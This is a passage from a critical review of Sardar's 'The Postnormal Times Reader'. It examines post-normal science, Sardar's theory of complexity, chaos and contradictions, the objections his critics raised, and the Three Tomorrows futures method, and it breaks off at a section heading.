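# The Postnormal Times Reader, edited by Ziauddin Sardar

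## How the book was made and what it contains

Ziauddin Sardar's *The Postnormal Times Reader* (2019) is a 382-page anthology of an introduction and nineteen essays. They are built around the idea that the present is an unstable interval in which old certainties about politics, economics and science are failing and nothing has yet replaced them. Sardar calls this interval "postnormal times". The topics range from the philosophy of science to Hollywood films, the Egyptian constitution and the future of Islam. Most of the book is by a small group of futurists (people who study possible futures for a living) who work with Sardar.

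Sardar is a British-Pakistani writer who has published more than fifty books. He edited *Futures*, a monthly journal of policy, planning and futures studies, from 1999 to 2012, and he directs the Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies (CPPFS), the research and consultancy network that first published the Reader. The Centre focuses on marginalised peoples and promotes "futures literacy", which roughly means thinking about several possible futures instead of predicting one. Sardar names no particular audience, but says he wants to give an overview of the theory and show how it applies to recent events. He opens with a speech from the film *Money Monster*, so he presumably had general readers in mind as well as colleagues. The International Institute of Islamic Thought (IIIT), a Virginia-based body devoted to Muslim scholarship, co-published the 2019 edition, and several of the essays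 deal directly with Muslim societies.

### Dates and editions

The Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies and its director, Sardar, give different years for the first edition. The reading list on the Centre's *Postnormal Times Theory* page gives London, 2016. Sardar's website gives 2017 in its entry for the International Institute of Islamic Thought's edition of *The Postnormal Times Reader* (2019).

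The text supports the 2017 date. In the current introduction, Sardar discusses the executive order of 27 January 2017 in which President Trump suspended refugee admissions and barred travellers from seven countries, and he cites a newspaper page from four days later. He also treats a Le Pen presidency in France as possible, so he had probably finished before the French vote that May. Some passages look older. For instance, he calls Ban Ki-moon the "outgoing" UN secretary-general, though Ban left office at the end of 2016. Perhaps the Centre planned the book for 2016 and finished it a few months late, or perhaps an earlier version existed.

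The IIIT edition followed in 2019. Sardar left the introduction's forecasts unchanged, including the one about Marine Le Pen, who had lost the French presidential election two years earlier. The Directory of Open Access Books lists the book as free to read through JSTOR, under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share it with attribution but not sell it or circulate altered versions. An abridgement and a second volume came later.

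### The 1993 paper on post-normal science

Sardar places "Science for the Post-Normal Age" first among the essays. It is the oldest text in the book and the source of the word "postnormal" in the book's title. Silvio Funtowicz, an Argentine mathematician, and Jerome Ravetz, a British philosopher of science, published it in *Futures* in 1993.

The name "post-normal science" plays on a term used by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who in 1962 called the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions "normal science". A normal scientist takes the foundations of the field for granted, handles uncertainty with standard techniques and has no reason to discuss values. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought that this kind of work had succeeded in the laboratory but was a poor guide to problems such as global warming, large-scale pollution or the extinction of species, where, they wrote, "facts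 are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They used "post-normal science" for the kind of inquiry that such problems need. Sardar later dropped the hyphen when he wrote of "postnormal times".

They first argue that a laboratory is reliable because an experimenter can isolate a small piece of nature and keep it pure and stable, which nobody can do with a climate. Data are scarce, even on what an undisturbed system would look like. Forecasts come from computer models, which researchers may be able to check only against other models. (This criticism was fairer in 1993 than it is now, since climate modellers have had three decades to compare forecasts with the weather that followed.) Governments also have to act before better evidence arrives.

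Funtowicz and Ravetz drew a diagram with two axes to sort problems. The horizontal axis, "systems uncertainties", shows how poorly people understand the system they are trying to manage. The vertical axis, "decision stakes", covers all the costs, benefits and value commitments of the parties involved. Nested bands spread out from the corner where the axes meet.

| Zone | Uncertainty | Decision stakes | Who judges the work |
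|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Technical: measurements are inexact, and standard routines cope | Low, with a simple purpose | Researchers and the users of the result |
| Professional consultancy | Methodological: theories or information may be unreliable, so the work calls for personal judgement | Higher, on behalf of a client | Clients as well |
| Post-normal science | Epistemological or ethical: the problem borders on ignorance, or nobody can say whose claims come first | High, with conflicting purposes | Everyone with a stake in the issue |

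Curiosity-driven research sits right in the corner. A doctor is a good example of the middle band because each case is unique, judgement plays a large part, and a patient who asks for a second opinion is not accusing anyone of incompetence. Funtowicz and Ravetz likewise say that it is unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis for a complex installation, and that members of the public who see the difference as a failure of science have mistaken consultancy for applied science.

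A problem reaches the outer band if *either* quantity is high. A decision about a technology can be post-normal even if engineers understand the technology quite well, because the people affected may want incompatible things.

Sea-level rise, one of the paper's examples, is far out on both axes. Human activity alters the biosphere, which alters the climate, which alters the sea, with delays, interactions and uncertainty at every step. At stake are people's homes in low-lying districts and harbour cities, which include most of the world's political and financial centres. Rebuilding and resettlement take so long that governments must start before the science is settled. Within this problem, calibrating a tide gauge is still applied science, and designing a sea wall for one port is still a consultant's job. But deciding which coasts to defend, and at whose expense, belongs in the outer band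 because no measurement can settle it. Funtowicz and Ravetz also say that the usual ranking of "hard" facts over "soft" values is reversed here, since the forecasts are soft, while what people are willing to accept is hard and decides whether a policy succeeds.

Problems can also move across the diagram as debate and research go on. A consensus formed that the health hazard of lead in petrol was unacceptable, even though conclusive evidence was lacking. Dioxin seemed to Funtowicz and Ravetz to be a "yo-yo risk", which experts kept rating higher and then lower.

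The diagram has no units, and Funtowicz and Ravetz offer it only as a heuristic, so two people may well put the same dispute in different places. This matters because a company that wants to exclude its critics from the discussion has good reason to call a dispute applied science.

Where specialists alone cannot vouch for the science behind a decision, Funtowicz and Ravetz propose an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps check the evidence, much as referees check a journal article. They argue that people who live beside a hazard notice its symptoms early and have good reason to test official reassurances. These people also bring "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official documents. Residents first spotted the pattern of symptoms that doctors later named Lyme disease. In AIDS research, patients, carers, activists and journalists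 all pressed scientists on their choice of problems, but this involvement also made it harder for researchers to run blinded trials in which some patients received no treatment.

Critics can reply that residents lack theory and have interests to protect. Funtowicz and Ravetz answer that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they fail to notice. They do less well with a question they raise themselves, whether the community should include people who want inconvenient data suppressed or whom no evidence could persuade. They say only that traditional science always had such members and that a shared ethic of integrity kept up the quality of the work. It is hard to see what would supply that ethic in a dispute between a chemical company and its neighbours. Their suggestion that complementary medicine is a typical case of post-normal science is not reassuring either, since a controlled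 trial can often settle whether a remedy works.

They mean post-normal science to complement the other kinds, though, and do not dispute the competence of specialists in their own fields. They argue for wider participation because they think it produces better science for this class of problem, not because of a general wish for more democracy.

### The four parts

The 1993 paper opens the part called Origins and Theory, followed by Sardar's "Welcome to Postnormal Times" (2010). Sardar argues that what Funtowicz and Ravetz had said about science is now true of economics, politics and society as a whole, because of complexity, chaos and contradictions. The rest of the book depends on this argument, which goes much further than the 1993 paper. The diagram in that paper shows post-normal problems alongside others that routine science handles well, whereas Sardar is describing a period of history.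 In "Postnormal Times Revisited" (2015) he answers critics of the earlier paper, adds examples and considers what the changes may mean for later generations.

Methods and Questions has four essays. Sardar and John Sweeney set out the Centre's futures method in "The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times". Sweeney applies it to the internet in "Infectious Connectivity", where he treats electromagnetic hypersensitivity, an illness that some people attribute to wireless signals, as an early sign of futures nobody has considered. In "Ignorance, Uncertainty and 'What-If?'" (1997), Ravetz urges scientists to ask what might happen as well as what is the case. Shirin Elahi, a specialist in risk and scenario planning, argues in "Here be Dragons" that scientists and organisations have undervalued uncertainty.

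The third part, Space and Time, is the longest, with eight essays that apply the theory to places and institutions:

- "Postnormal Artefacts": Sardar divides the years since 1920 into four periods, the last starting in 2005, and lists typical products of each. Banksy is his postnormal painter. He admits that the divisions are arbitrary.
- "Global Weirding": Sweeney writes about climate extremes, beginning with an Iranian town where the heat index passed 74 degrees Celsius.
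- "East-West in Postnormal Times": Sardar attacks the habit, which he traces to Kipling, of treating East and West as eternal opposites.
- "European Union's Contradictions": Jordi Serra accuses the EU of putting capital before people, with the Cyprus bailout as evidence.
- "Postnormal America at the Movies": Scott Jordan reads *American Sniper* and *The Revenant* as portraits of a confused country.
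- "Postnormal Governance": Serra looks at Ukraine, Egypt and Spain and argues that governments can no longer expect one action to have one effect.
- "Postnormal Japan": Jordan presents Japan as a country with long practice in absorbing change.
- "The Middle East in Postnormal Times": Sardar compares the constitutions that Egypt and Tunisia drafted after the Arab Spring, and credits Tunisia's relative stability to the greater room it made for diversity.

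Serra's essay on governance is the most closely tied to the 1993 paper. He wants to bring the extended peer community from science into all public decisions, with housewives and shift workers taking part alongside academics. He concedes that "we do not really know how to shape viable policies for postnormal times", and does not say how such a community would decide when its members disagree.

The last section, Lives and Works, has four essays. In "The Game of Religious Thrones" Jordan uses the television series *Game of Thrones* to discuss how tiny religious groups acquire global influence. One of his cases is a Florida pastor who had no more than two dozen followers but set off riots abroad by threatening to burn a Qur'an. In "Islamic Futures in Postnormal Times" Sardar complains that Muslim writers hardly ever discuss the future, and finds a better model in *The Future of Islam*, which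 the English writer Wilfrid Scawen Blunt published in 1882. Ravetz returns to his own subject in "Science and Scientists in Postnormal Age". In "Creativity and Leadership in Postnormal Times" Alfonso Montuori and Gabrielle Donnelly call for new ideas that address people's most basic assumptions.

### Authors and origins of the texts

The contents page misspells two contributors' names, with "Mantouri" for Montuori and "Shrin" for Shirin Elahi. A small group wrote most of the book. Of the twenty texts, counting the introduction, fifteen are by Sardar, Sweeney, Serra and Jordan, who were respectively the Centre's director, deputy director, research director and one of its fellows. Sardar wrote seven alone and an eighth with Sweeney. Ravetz, who had earlier produced two books with Sardar, wrote or co-wrote three. Only Elahi's essay and the one by Montuori and Donnelly come from outside this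 group.

Fifteen texts are reprints, some of them revised. Six come from *Futures*: the 1993 paper, Ravetz's "What-If?", Elahi's essay, Sardar's two founding papers and "The Three Tomorrows". Sardar was still the journal's editor when "Welcome to Postnormal Times" and Elahi's essay appeared there. Four more first appeared in *East-West Affairs*, a short-lived journal that carried the Centre's early work: Sardar on East and West, both of Serra's essays, and Ravetz on scientists. "Global Weirding" and the film essay are from *Critical Muslim*, a quarterly that Sardar edits. Of the remaining three reprints, "Postnormal Artefacts" is from *World Future Review*, the Middle East essay reworks an article in the *American Journal of Islamic Social Sciences*, and "Infectious Connectivity" was a chapter in an academic volume on the internet. According to Sardar, the other five texts were written specially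 for the Reader: his introduction, "Postnormal Japan", "The Game of Religious Thrones", "Islamic Futures" and the essay on creativity.

An essay's first publication date therefore does not always show when its argument was written. The Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies lists Serra's governance essay under March 2014, but the version in the book quotes a television interview from October 2016. Sardar's Middle East essay grew out of a 2013 article but discusses the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016.

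Sardar promises in the introduction that the Reader will always have "diversity and plurality at its core", and he invites contributions to later editions, but the selection is narrower than that promise. The issue of *Futures* that published Elahi's essay in 2011 also included articles by Stephen Healy, on post-normal science in postnormal times, and by Montuori, on what might lie beyond postnormal times. The book includes neither, and readers see the early debate over the theory mainly through Sardar's reply to it.

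## What the book means by postnormal times

Sardar has hardly changed his definition of postnormal times since he first gave it in a London lecture in October 2009. He defines them as a period when "old orthodoxies are dying, new ones have yet to be born" and little seems to make sense. *Welcome to postnormal times*, the published version of the lecture, portrays the old normal as a comfortable time when winters were cold, the economy grew, politicians mostly kept to the rules and children had a secure future. When things went wrong, people isolated the problem and used an established discipline, such as economics or medicine, to find an answer.

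"Postnormal Times Revisited" (2015) formally defines normal as what people encounter frequently and accept as the dominant way of "being, doing and knowing". In this definition, tradition and academic disciplines support what is normal, and people can predict and control it. Sardar's examples are far less comfortable than the picture from 2010. They include predatory capitalism, polluting industries, racism and misogyny, as well as "runaway technology" and "broken government", which are hard to reconcile with prediction and control. Sardar was now using "normal" partly to describe the world and partly to list things he wanted to end.

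He adds that the opposite of normal is abnormal, not postnormal. He doesn't expand on this, but the 2010 paper suggests what he means. An abnormal event departs from a standard that still works, as when one badly run bank fails and the regulator closes it. Conditions are postnormal when the standard has stopped working and the regulator's usual remedy does nothing or does harm. Sardar prefers "postnormal" to more dramatic labels because it doesn't sound apocalyptic and allows that people can shape what comes next.

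### From networks to uncertainty

In the introduction, Sardar starts from the largely undisputed premise that the world is globalised and densely networked. He derives four features of change from this, the four Ss: speed, scale, scope and simultaneity. A local event can quickly affect the remotest parts of the planet, and several such events can happen at once. The Taliban shot the Pakistani schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai in October 2012. By October 2014 she had addressed the UN, published an autobiography and won the Nobel Peace Prize. When the US government let Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, banks in several countries got into trouble at the same time.

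Such cases support the claims about speed and reach reasonably well. There is much less evidence for the claim that crises have never coincided like this before. In 2010 Sardar cited an IBM advertisement and a speech in which Ban Ki-moon said that food, fuel, flu and financial crises were arriving all at once. In the introduction he also treats a sequence of events as causal, writing that the Brexit vote led to Trump's election, which led to the "No" vote in Italy's referendum, without explaining how.

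Sardar then turns to the three Cs: complexity, chaos and contradictions. Complexity means that nobody can solve one problem without running into several others. His best example is the swine flu of 2009. Its apparent centre was a Mexican town five miles from a giant pig farm, so it was perhaps a problem of intensive farming as well as medicine. The farm existed because shoppers wanted cheap meat, and air travel turned a local outbreak into a pandemic. Sardar supports this with an argument from the philosopher Paul Cilliers, which is the most carefully argued step in his case. People can understand a complex system only through models, and every model leaves something out. The missing parts still interact with the rest, sometimes with disproportionate effects, so nobody can say in advance how much the omission matters.

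Sardar uses "chaos" to mean that change accelerates, prediction rarely works and small causes have large effects. He mostly has in mind positive feedback, where each change prompts more of the same, as when falling share prices trigger computer programs to sell, which pushes prices down further. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for systems that follow fixed rules but in which tiny initial differences grow until long-range forecasts fail. The weather is chaotic in this sense, though summer is still reliably warmer than winter. A bank run involves positive feedback but may not be very hard to predict. Sardar switches between the two meanings, which makes some ordinary upheavals sound more mysterious than they are.

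Contradictions arise because groups want incompatible things and because every policy leaves somebody worse off. Sardar is most interested in two. The first is that change is accelerating (scientists took 15 years to sequence HIV but 31 days to sequence the SARS virus), while Britain's class system and poverty in Africa hardly change. The second is that people know more than ever but remain ignorant of other cultures and of the risks in their own inventions. These tensions are real, but his appeal to Newton's law of action and reaction doesn't help his case, because the law concerns forces between bodies, not politics.

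Sardar gives three accounts of how the Cs are related.

| Text | What causes what |
|---|---|
| "Welcome to Postnormal Times" (2010) | Global connections make problems complex. Complexity is a precondition of chaos. A complex world that behaves chaotically throws up contradictions. |
| "Postnormal Times Revisited" (2015) | Scale, networks and acceleration generate all three Cs, in proportions that vary from case to case. |
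| Introduction (2017) | Complexity and contradictions come together, and chaos is the common outcome. |

In the introduction he also calls the Ss and Cs "independent, autonomous forces", a few lines after deriving one of the Cs from the other two. The order matters for policy. If contradictions such as inequality cause chaos, reducing inequality should make society calmer, but if chaos produces contradictions, a government would do better to start with the networks, perhaps by slowing down automated trading. Sardar doesn't mention or explain the change in order.

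All this produces uncertainty, which Sardar calls the only definite outcome. His example is BSE, the cattle disease that broke out in Britain in the 1980s. Advisers had to weigh the cost of mass slaughter against a small chance that people would catch the disease. Cats caught it in 1990, doctors confirmed a human form in 1996, and for years nobody knew whether to expect a few deaths or a great many. By February 2009 the human form had killed 164 people in Britain. The case shows very well what it is like to decide without the facts, but it doesn't support Sardar's conclusion that nobody can describe anything with certainty.

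### Control, progress, modernisation and efficiency

Sardar then argues that people must give up the idea that they can control and manage events. He also argues that progress, modernisation and efficiency have become "dangerously obsolete". Cilliers's argument rules out complete control, but people rarely need it. Although British officials understood BSE poorly, they ended the epidemic in cattle, largely by banning the feed that spread it.

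Sardar argues against progress, by which he mainly means endless economic growth, on the grounds that the planet is finite. He admits that industry and better farming proved Malthus wrong, and that the report *Limits to Growth* came just before the greatest expansion of consumer wealth in history. In 2015 he adds the investor Jeremy Grantham's calculation that if the ancient Egyptians' wealth had grown by 4.5 per cent a year for 3,000 years, it would now fill 2.5 billion billion solar systems. This is a good argument against physical growth at that rate for ever. But Sardar also says that even 0.1 per cent would break the system. At that rate wealth would grow about twentyfold in 3,000 years, and the world economy has grown by more than that since 1900.

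His case against modernisation rests on examples. Indian farmers grew 130,000 varieties of rice before the 1970s and only 3,000 after their agriculture was modernised, and he thinks each reform of Britain's National Health Service has made it less effective. The rice figures are a serious warning about lost diversity. His conclusion, that modern institutions cannot be part of the solution because they caused the problem, does not follow. (A fire brigade may use petrol engines.)

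Sardar's argument against efficiency is stronger. It draws on the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Similarly, new motorway lanes attract new traffic, and manufacturers have made fridges bigger as well as more efficient. Whether the extra use outweighs the saving depends on the case, but Sardar writes as though it always does.

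### Virtues, imagination and polylogue

Sardar argues that because nobody can fully understand or control events, people need humility, accountability and modesty. He bases humility on complexity, since no single model or method covers everything, accountability on chaos, since a few reckless bankers can now wreck the lives of millions, and modesty on the limits of what anyone can know. This argument holds even if the period is less unusual than he thinks, but he is vaguer about how the rich and powerful would come to adopt these virtues. He also calls imagination the "only tool" that takes people beyond simple analysis, but he doesn't argue that it is the only one or explain how to use it; the Three Tomorrows method came later.

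In 2010 Sardar thought that people could manage contradictions through dialogue. In the introduction he says that dialogue is no longer enough for such a diverse world and proposes "polylogues", a term from the cultural theorist Julia Kristeva. A polylogue is a structured exchange in which many perspectives and kinds of reasoning meet and produce a new synthesis. On this view, people cannot resolve contradictions and can only transcend them.

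The best support for the idea is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Sardar cites in the 2015 essay. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to counter. A thermostat that can only switch on the heating is no use in a heatwave. Sardar concludes that a complex society needs plural perspectives. This is plausible, although a society with many opinions may still lack workable responses. Ashby's law is also an odd choice for Sardar, because it is about how to achieve control, which he has told his readers to abandon.

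A harder problem is how a polylogue should handle false claims. In 2010 Sardar wrote that where there are no right or wrong answers, everyone is equally likely to hold part of a solution. In the introduction he complains that people now dismiss scientific evidence, and he blames postmodernists for teaching that all truths are relative. He can hardly hold both positions without a rule for telling a neglected perspective from a lie, and he doesn't supply one. Funtowicz and Ravetz left much the same gap in their idea of an extended peer community.

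### The petrol protests and the flash crash

The 2015 essay gives four conditions for a system to go postnormal: networks, complexity, positive feedback and contradictions. Two of Sardar's own cases are a fair test of these conditions.

In September 2000 British lorry drivers protested about the price of fuel. Sardar says they began with a simple, unorganised demonstration, but that mobile phones turned them into a network. A small group could move quickly from one depot to the next and stop tankers leaving, and more joined in as the news spread. The government and the public did not take them very seriously until they had nearly brought the country to a halt.

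The 2000 protests seem to meet all four conditions, but they fit the definition of postnormal times much less well, since no orthodoxy died. The blockades ended after about a week, the petrol stations filled up again and the same government stayed in office. Mobile phones probably made the protests faster and cheaper to organise, but this sort of disruption didn't require them. In January 1979 striking lorry drivers, who had only landlines, picketed ports and refineries and left much of Britain short of petrol.

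The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a stronger case. Sardar quotes the journalist Andrew Smith, who describes how the price of E-mini futures, Chicago contracts that traders watch as a guide to the wider market, began to fluctuate at about half past two. Selling spread to other exchanges. Within minutes the Dow Jones index had fallen 600 points, further than on the news of Lehman's collapse, and at 2.47 it was heading for a loss of 1,000. Then prices rose as steeply as they had fallen. Sardar sees this as the natural behaviour of a network of computers that trade with one another too fast for anyone to intervene. The crash plainly involved speed, complexity and feedback, and no earlier market could have fallen and recovered so quickly.

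Sardar gives no test for when a system stops being postnormal, so it is unclear whether the market was still postnormal at three o'clock. If it was not, a system can stop being postnormal while its networks, algorithms and conflicting interests all remain in place, so the four conditions are not enough to make a system postnormal. If it was, "postnormal" covers long stretches of calm trading as well as crashes, and a quiet market is no evidence against the theory. Sardar's remark that such networks have "a tendency to go chaotic and crash" suggests he would say the market was still postnormal.

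A simple safeguard did some good in this system, which Sardar presents as ungovernable. The Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2.45, and prices there steadied and then began to rise soon after trading resumed. Smith writes that nobody could shut the system down because its circuit breakers worked only until 2.30, but the Chicago safeguard was separate from these.

### The critics and Sardar's replies

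The most common objection is that times were never normal. In the blog post *Para-normal?*, Bray (2010), a sociologist who had spent years surveying climate scientists, asked why the First World War, the Spanish flu, the Depression and the Second World War did not count as times of uncertainty and upheaval. He also asked which "we" had known what to do in normal times, and cited thalidomide and Hiroshima as products of that confidence.

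Sardar does not mention Bray, but in 2015 he answers the general question. He says that what is normal varies with time and place, and that people once regarded slavery and serfdom as normal. This works as a definition, because a way of life can be dominant without being good. It also strengthens Bray's point, since the years from 1914 to 1945 destroyed one dominant order and ended with another. Sardar's remaining defence is that people have never before faced so many problems at once, or such fast change and such close connections, but he doesn't measure any of these quantities.

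Rakesh Kapoor, an Indian futurist, objected that the idea came from the West. In his abstract in NUSAP's *Special Issue on Post Normal Science, Futures, March 2011* (2011), he says that Sardar captures a Western mood of despair after terrorism, recession and climate change, while most of Asia is confident about the future. He argues that countries such as India need more modernisation and efficiency to save and improve lives. He agrees with Sardar that the West's twentieth-century normality was an illusion, because industry had ignored the harm it did to health and the environment.

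Sardar replies that the theory is neither Western nor Eastern. He argues that India cannot escape global economic shocks or a changing climate, and that the movement of power towards Asia is itself a postnormal phenomenon. He is right about India's exposure. But if Western gloom and Asian success both count as signs of postnormal times, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against the theory. Sardar also doesn't directly answer Kapoor's case for modernisation. He concedes that much of rural India lacks electricity, clean water and health care, but this is why Kapoor wants more modernisation. The 2010 paper, with its references to Eton, Oxbridge and the NHS, does read as though it was written from a London point of view.

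Sam Cole, another futurist, made fun of the three Cs. In his abstract on the NUSAP page, he compares postnormal times with the strange years after the Black Death, when English poets revived alliterative verse, and asks whether utopian futures studies have become a substitute for prayer. According to Sardar, Cole thought that people fall back on alliterative triads when they lack an empirical connection between their ideas. Sardar answers that researchers have spent decades gathering evidence on post-normal science, that the evidence for complexity is overwhelming, and that alliteration helps people remember an argument.

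I think Cole's argument is stronger, because evidence that the world is complex does not show that complexity, chaos and contradictions are connected in the way Sardar describes.

 The three different orders of cause suggest that the connection was never very firm.

Jay Gary was friendlier to the idea, which he called "embryonic", and wanted to give it a mechanism from the ecologist C. S. Holling. In Holling's adaptive cycle, an ecosystem grows, becomes rigid, breaks down and reorganises, as a forest does before and after a fire, and small cycles nest inside larger ones. Sardar accepts that the theory needs a more robust framework, but rejects as too apocalyptic Gary's suggestion that the world has entered the "Omega phase", Holling's name for the breakdown. Sardar perhaps missed an opportunity here, because Holling's breakdown leads to renewal, much as Sardar expects postnormal times to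 lead to a new normal, and the cycle would have given him at least a rough account of how they end.

Cubitt, Hassan and Volkmer complained in *Postnormal network futures* (2010) that Sardar had left out the role of knowledge, which was moving from individuals into technical networks. They argued that these networks were becoming powers alongside nations and markets. Sardar told his readers in 2015 to take the suggestion seriously.

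Sardar's most important concession, made in reply to Kapoor, is that not every part of the world has gone postnormal, though he adds that every part can. The concession is sensible, and it turns a claim about the whole age into one about particular places and systems. But the claim that every part can go postnormal is almost impossible to refute, because a calm country may not have done so yet. Sardar himself says that the theory ought to have "some predictive element". He could supply one by saying how networked or contradictory a system must be before it becomes postnormal, and then checking whether such systems do suffer more crises. Without thresholds, his forecasts tend to cover every outcome, such as the forecast that capitalism will either collapse or create a new order.

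Sardar made a bolder forecast in 2010, warning that the next economic meltdown or pandemic would spell "the end of civilisation as we know it". Covid-19 killed millions of people and closed much of the world economy for a time, but civilisation remained recognisable. The postnormal period also has no end date, and *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2* (Sardar, Miah and Jordan, 2024) was still using the name fourteen years after the first paper.

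Sardar says the Reader embodies polylogue, but it includes his replies to Kapoor, Cole and Gary and none of their papers. He names his critics, quotes them and thanks them for useful contributions. Still, readers who have only the book will not learn that Kapoor wanted more efficiency for India or that Gary had proposed a mechanism for the theory.

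## The Three Tomorrows method

The Three Tomorrows is the Centre's method for studying the future. Its users examine three periods together, from the next few years to more than two decades ahead, and look in each for systems that might go postnormal. In *The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times*, Sardar and Sweeney (2016) mainly want to help people notice dangers they would normally overlook. They think older methods do this badly.

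### The case against older methods

Futurists often write scenarios, which are stories about how the future might turn out, and organisations test their plans against them. Planners usually want a scenario to be plausible. Sardar and Sweeney point out that "plausible" comes from a Latin word meaning "worthy of applause", and argue that a plausible scenario mainly reflects what people find acceptable today. They prefer the American futurist Jim Dator's rule that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous.

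The complaint is reasonable, though the Latin is weak evidence for it. In 2006, few American banks would have taken seriously a scenario in which house prices fell nationwide. But Dator's rule doesn't work in reverse, because most ridiculous ideas about the future are wrong. Sardar and Sweeney don't say how a planner with time for only four scenarios should choose among these ideas.

Sardar and Sweeney also criticise Three Horizons, a method that began as a tool for business strategy. Its users draw a graph with time along the bottom and "strategic fit", or how well a way of doing things suits its circumstances, up the side. Today's dominant system starts high and declines, while a small innovation starts low and grows until it takes over. A curve between them represents the conflict as one gives way to the other. Sardar and Sweeney object that the graph places this conflict some years away,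 although it has already begun, and that smooth curves encourage people to expect orderly change. A company might prepare for "a future that might have already passed". Still, they say their own method can be used alongside Three Horizons.

### Manufactured normalcy

Sardar and Sweeney take their explanation of why people fail to notice rapid change from Venkatesh Rao's essay *Welcome to the Future Nauseous*, published on the blog Ribbonfarm in 2012. Rao's main example is the airline passenger. Airlines keep climb rates, banking angles and acceleration within strict limits, so someone travelling at 500 miles an hour feels nothing that an ancestor couldn't have felt in a fast chariot or a boat. Very occasionally an airliner drops 10,000 feet in a few seconds, and the passengers are unprepared for what flying feels like.

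Rao uses the term "manufactured normalcy field" for the habits and metaphors that make new things feel familiar. A smartphone is a small computer that designers present as a telephone. Rao thinks people could just as naturally have seen it as a pocket calculator that lets them talk to their friends.

Sardar and Sweeney make the idea more political. They link it to *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book about the media, and argue that powerful institutions and technology companies help decide what seems normal. On Ribbonfarm, Rao is more interested in product design, and he disagrees with postnormal theory on an important point. "We needn't worry about acceleration," he writes, because the greater danger is that old metaphors will stretch until they pop like an over-inflated balloon. Sardar and Sweeney, who treat acceleration as one of the main features of the age,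 don't mention this disagreement. They could have used the balloon image, since it suggests why a long apparent calm might end suddenly.

### Creep, lag and burst

Sardar and Sweeney use three terms to describe how a system changes. "Postnormal creep" is its drift towards postnormality as it becomes more complex and connected, and as television and social media amplify small events. They cite the Arab Spring and the protests in Ferguson and Baltimore as cases where communications technology sped up this drift. "Postnormal lag" is people's denial that this is happening, and climate change denial is the obvious example. "Postnormal burst" is the point at which the system becomes fully postnormal and nobody can avoid the consequences.

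Their example of a burst is surprisingly small. In December 2013 an American public relations executive, about to fly from Heathrow to Cape Town, posted a joke about AIDS and race to her 170 Twitter followers. By the time she landed eleven hours later, she was the most discussed subject on Twitter worldwide, and she soon lost her job. This is a good example of speed and feedback, but her career collapsed while Twitter carried on as before, so it isn't clear which system had gone postnormal.

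Lag is a useful idea where there is independent evidence of the danger, as with climate change. Without such evidence, a futurist could too easily use it against anyone who doubts a forecast.

### The three horizons

Each of the three "tomorrows" has its own kind of uncertainty and ignorance, and an animal that stands for the surprises users should look for. Sardar and Sweeney also give a list of questions for each.

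| | Extended Present | Familiar Futures | Unthought Futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | Next 5 to 10 years | About 10 to 20 years ahead | More than 20 years ahead |
| Uncertainty | Surface: the direction of change is known, but its size and probability are not | Shallow: many futures are possible, and even the direction is hard to tell | Deep: existing ways of thinking cannot make sense of the change |
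| Ignorance | Plain: research or listening to others can remove it | Vincible: only the future can supply the answer | Invincible: people do not know what they are missing |
| Animal | Black elephant | Black swan | Black jellyfish |
| A question for users | What obvious dangers are we ignoring? | What do people think would never happen? | What might quickly escalate and have an extreme impact? |

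Existing trends have settled much of the Extended Present, though they leave the details open. In 2014 the editor of a gadget magazine boasted that he had predicted Apple's "iWatch" almost four years earlier. Wearable computers were an established trend by then, so the prediction took little foresight, and he got the name wrong. Another company had registered "iWatch" in 2008, and Apple called its product the Apple Watch.

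Familiar Futures come from films, advertisements and corporate forecasts, which make a distant period seem well known. Sardar and Sweeney suggest that the robots of *Star Wars* have turned into military machines and that Disneyland inspired Putrajaya in Malaysia and modern Mecca. They show resemblances, but not that anyone copied anything. They call the ignorance here "vincible", and it concerns matters such as the long-term effects of genetically modified food, which they think people can learn only by living with it for a generation. The word is odd because in Catholic theology it describes ignorance that a person could overcome with reasonable effort, whereas Sardar and Sweeney mean ignorance that nobody can overcome yet.

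Unthought Futures are not unthinkable, but people's assumptions keep them from considering these possibilities. The only remedy is to question the assumptions.

Users can also treat the kinds of ignorance as a rough diagnosis. They begin by gathering more information. If the uncertainty keeps growing, they ask what research could settle the matter and how long it would take. If the situation has become chaotic, they ask whether their whole way of understanding it has failed. This is probably the most practical idea in the paper, because it may stop an organisation from commissioning another study when more data won't help.

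The link between uncertainty and dates is weaker. Demographers can estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 25 years much better than anyone can forecast next month's share prices. Sardar and Sweeney tell users to examine all three tomorrows at once, and they accept that unthought possibilities can turn up in each. If so, we can infer little from an event's date about what kind of ignorance surrounds it.

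### Elephants, swans and jellyfish

Sardar and Sweeney call their three animals the Menagerie of Postnormal Potentialities. The term "black elephant" comes from Vinay Gupta, a writer on disaster planning. He meant an event that experts widely predict and others ignore, until it happens and everyone claims nobody could have seen it coming. PHCC, a New Zealand public health organisation outside Sardar's circle, applies the term to Covid-19 and argues that people knew about the threat of a pandemic and knew they would ignore it.

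"Black swan" is Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for an event with a huge impact that even experts don't expect. Such events can be welcome.

Sweeney invented the concept of the black jellyfish, an ordinary thing that positive feedback turns into a large problem. He had in mind real jellyfish, which benefit from overfishing, pollution and warmer, more acidic seas. In 1999 a swarm shut down a power station in the Philippines. About 40 million people lost electricity for around ten minutes, and rumours of a military coup became so strong that the president issued a denial. In September 2013 jellyfish blocked the cooling-water intake of a nuclear reactor at Oskarshamn in Sweden.

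The black jellyfish suits the theory best of the three because it describes a process and gives people something to watch for. But its place in the furthest future is puzzling, because all of Sweeney's examples had already happened. Jellyfish had shut the same Swedish reactor in 2005, so by 2013 the danger was arguably a black elephant.

### Warning signs and policy

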